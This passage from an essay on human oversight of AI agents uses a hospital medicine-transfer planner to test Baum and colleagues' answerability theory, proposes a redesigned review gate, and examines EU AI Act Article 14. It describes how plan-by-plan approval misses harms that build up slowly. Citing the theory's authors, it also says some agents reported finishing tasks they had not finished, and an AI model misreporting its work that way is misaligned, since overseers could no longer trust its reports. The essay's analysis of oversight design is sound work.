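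For this to work, the software has to meet three demands. *Articulability* means that the agenda can express reasons along with their exceptions. For example, the head's secretary may decline unsolicited requests from journalists, unless the journalist is an old collaborator. A closed list of rules fails this demand even if it gives the right answer each time. *Inspectability* means that a person can compare the trajectory with the agenda in a reasonable amount of time, so a million justifications that nobody could read would fail. *Modifiability* means that a change to one consideration reaches the agent reliably and before the next inspection. A system that needs complete retraining for every correction fails this demand.

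### Answerable without being at fault

Suppose the chief pharmacist writes a careful agenda and inspects the transfers every day, but an outbreak that nobody could have foreseen leaves a patient at the rural hospital without an antibiotic. Many theories would imply a responsibility gap here. Baum and colleagues hold that the pharmacist must still answer for the outcome, a position they call strict moral answerability.

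Being answerable means owing an explanation, which is different from deserving blame. She might justify the reserve she set by showing that it was right given what anyone knew. Or she might concede that it was too small but offer an excuse, such as faulty public health data. The question of blame arises only if she can do neither. The patient's family may demand the explanation because the reserve existed to protect patients like theirs, and they keep this right even if nobody can reconstruct why the software chose that hospital.

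The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for harms they had an opportunity to respond to in the situation. Maximilian Kiener, one of the paper's four writers, replies that the chance to take precautions beforehand also counts. If someone's role obliges them to guard against a type of harm, they can respond to the reasons against it long before a particular case arises. This reply is fairly convincing for a chief pharmacist who sets the reserves, but much less so for a reviewer who can't set them. The theory therefore gives the hospital group no reason to make its reviewers answer for the week.

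Baum and colleagues would also hold the software company responsible if the pharmacist set a sound reserve and the orchestrator didn't keep to it. The pharmacist and the company can both be fully responsible for the same harm, because responsibility is not a fixed quantity that people divide between them. Baum and colleagues leave open the separate question of who must pay compensation.

Their theory covers one person supervising one or more agents, and they explicitly set aside cases where several people share the oversight or an institution is in charge. Both are true of the hospital group, so the theory fits it only if the group first makes somebody the author of the agenda.

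### Does the argument defeat a gate between cycles?

Approving each cycle's plan falls between checking single actions and reviewing patterns afterwards, so an argument against those two doesn't automatically apply to it. In the example, an hour of review a day covers roughly 1,800 service calls, which hardly defeats the purpose of having an agent. Because the reviewer sees the whole plan before it runs, they can catch a harm that fits inside one plan, such as a step that takes a drug from a hospital with an outbreak.

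This depends on the length of the cycle. If the group replanned every half hour, the same ten-minute review would take eight hours a day, and approving plans would start to resemble approving actions. If each plan covered 24 hours, ten minutes would be too little time to review each step.

The approval gate fails for harms that build up over many plans, as Baum and colleagues would predict, but a better screen could reveal those harms in time. The limit is therefore less "structural" than they suggest, at least for systems that work in cycles. Their account allows for a gate with such a screen, since they expect inspection at several intervals, from a single session to a long-term review.

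Their argument is stronger on the standard a reviewer would use to judge the figures. A 20 per cent drop may be harmless for bandages and alarming for an antibiotic, and three reviewers working alone could set three different limits. Somebody still has to decide the group's limits beforehand and make the planner keep to them.

### Oversight for show, luck and waiting

Baum and colleagues accept that their proposal could create an illusion of control. A written agenda, inspection records and a history of revisions can look impressive even when nobody exercises control, so an organisation could use them for show. They reply that their demands make the pretence easier to identify, though they don't claim to prevent it. For instance, an agenda with reasons and exceptions differs visibly from a box-ticking form, and the person remains answerable however good the paperwork is. Somebody still has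 to check, and the hospital group could do so by planting faults in the material the pharmacist inspects, as it could for its reviewers.

Another objection concerns moral luck, the way people's moral standing can depend on things outside their control. Two pharmacists might write equally careful agendas, but an outbreak might strike only one of their hospitals and involve the one drug her agenda didn't mention. It would be unfair to call her agenda negligent for that reason. Baum and colleagues answer that both pharmacists are answerable for what their systems do, whatever happens. Luck affects whether an answer ends in a justification, an excuse or blame. Only one of the two will have to face a grieving family, but this view avoids treating her bad luck as a fault.

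The work is also demanding, and a person without enough time or suitable tools will fail at it even if the software is sound. Patients can't contest a decision unless an institution recognises their right to do so.

Baum and colleagues take the strictest position on systems that can't meet the three demands. They want organisations to wait until a high-risk agent can be overseen in this way, and they reject weakening the demands to suit the technology. They think current agents probably don't meet the demands in any serious sense, citing the agents that reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

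Waiting can also harm patients if pharmacists ordering by hand leave more wards short than the software would. The hospital group might reasonably split the decision, letting the software order supplies that are easy to replace while pharmacists keep ordering scarce drugs until the planner can follow an agenda for them.

### A redesigned gate

The hospital group could make four changes to its gate. The times and limits below are illustrative.

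Beside each transfer, the screen would show how much of that medicine the sending hospital had lost to transfers over the last 30 plans. Reviewers would then see changes made during other shifts, whereas before, each saw only a third of the plans. On the 12th plan of the example, the reviewer would learn that the hospital had already lost 199 vials, a fifth of its stock.

If reading the figure took five seconds a step, each review would take 3 minutes 20 seconds longer, adding 20 minutes a day. The figure's accuracy depends on the records behind it. A reviewer might also come to regard the loss it shows as normal. For example, if each plan took half a per cent of the stock, the screen would show a loss of about 14 per cent for plan after plan.

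**Stock transfers need a limit** that applies to the remaining stock. A cap on each plan would not help, because no plan in the example took more than 20 vials. The table gives the rural hospital's stock under three rules, starting from 1,000 vials.

| Rule | Each plan takes 2%, after 30 plans | Each plan takes 0.5%, after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 545 | 431 |
| No plan may take more than 20 vials | 545 | 431 |
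| No transfer may leave fewer than 800 vials | 801 | 802 |

The minimum stock guards against slow losses because it doesn't reset each Monday. It also gives the planning software one of the boundaries in the agenda, so the software can look for another plan without waiting for a reviewer to object.

Over the five days, though, the larger hospitals receive 256 fewer vials, which they had sound reasons to request, and the group must buy more or find them elsewhere. Setting minimums for all 6,000 combinations of hospital and medicine would also take 100 hours at a minute each, while setting them for only the 50 most critical medicines would take ten. A rigid minimum would be the kind of closed rule that Baum and colleagues reject, so the chief pharmacist should be able to make an exception, for example when a patient elsewhere needs the drug tonight and a delivery is due in the morning.

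**Urgent events should trigger a review during the cycle.** After a coach crash at one o'clock, the plan would no longer go unreviewed until four. If emergency admissions rose suddenly or a drug was recalled, the software would hold any affected van that had not left and call the reviewer. Rejecting a transfer at this point must cancel it, because going back to the old plan would send the same van.

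Three such reviews a day, at ten minutes each, would take half an hour and delay some vans unnecessarily. The software would need live data from the emergency departments and would miss any event that nobody had listed. Too many false alarms could tire reviewers, as repeated requests may have tired the testers in Anthropic's experiment.

**One person would see every cycle.** Nobody can approve plans at midnight, four in the morning and noon every day, so the shift reviewers would keep doing that. The chief pharmacist would read the previous day's six plans each morning, which takes an hour at 15 seconds a step. She would then both know the whole trajectory and be answerable for it, and would be the natural person to write the agenda. This addresses the earlier problem, where the engineer understood the danger but the managers expected the blame.

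She needs the power to change the minimums and stop the system. Without it, the group would only have moved the blame for failures from the reviewers to her, leaving her in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. She also needs a deputy for weekends and holidays. Her reading can't replace the minimums because it can come up to a day late, and by then six plans that each took 2 per cent of a hospital's remaining stock would have taken 11 per cent in total.

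Together the changes would raise the daily work from 60 minutes to about 170. They would still not catch an unrefrigerated van booked for insulin, because that requires a rule in the booking service.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, makes human oversight a legal requirement for systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the general rule, which INNOQ's *Article 14* reproduces, developers must design such a system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The list on the European Commission's *Article 14* page covers what those people must be able to do:

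- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, known as automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

If Article 14 applied to the hospital group, the original gate would have trouble meeting the last two requirements, because the reviewer can disregard a new plan but can't reverse the old one or stop the system between reviews. The redesigned gate comes closer, since the reviewer can cancel a transfer and the chief pharmacist can stop the system. On automation bias, the article requires only that people be able to stay aware of it, which is modest given how many reviewers missed faults even when they checked.

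*Article 14* sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border work. A second reviewer would help the hospital group less, because two people looking at the same single plan would both miss the week's pattern.

Article 14 puts its duties on providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market. A separate article requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills. Baum and colleagues think their three demands are compatible with Article 14, and that writing the agenda could fall under the deployer's duties. They leave open whether a deployer who writes one, such as a hospital group that only sets some minimum stocks, might change the system so substantially that it becomes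 a provider, with a provider's duties.

It is also unclear how anyone would check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls it a continuing challenge to define when oversight is "effective" or when overseers understand a system well enough. The four properties don't settle this because they also lack a threshold.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The requirements for the high-risk uses listed in the law's Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). Those for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law apply from 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

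The law firm's examples of Annex III fields include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Moving medicines between hospitals doesn't clearly belong to any of them, so the hospital group might never be subject to Article 14, even if its patients depend heavily on the system.
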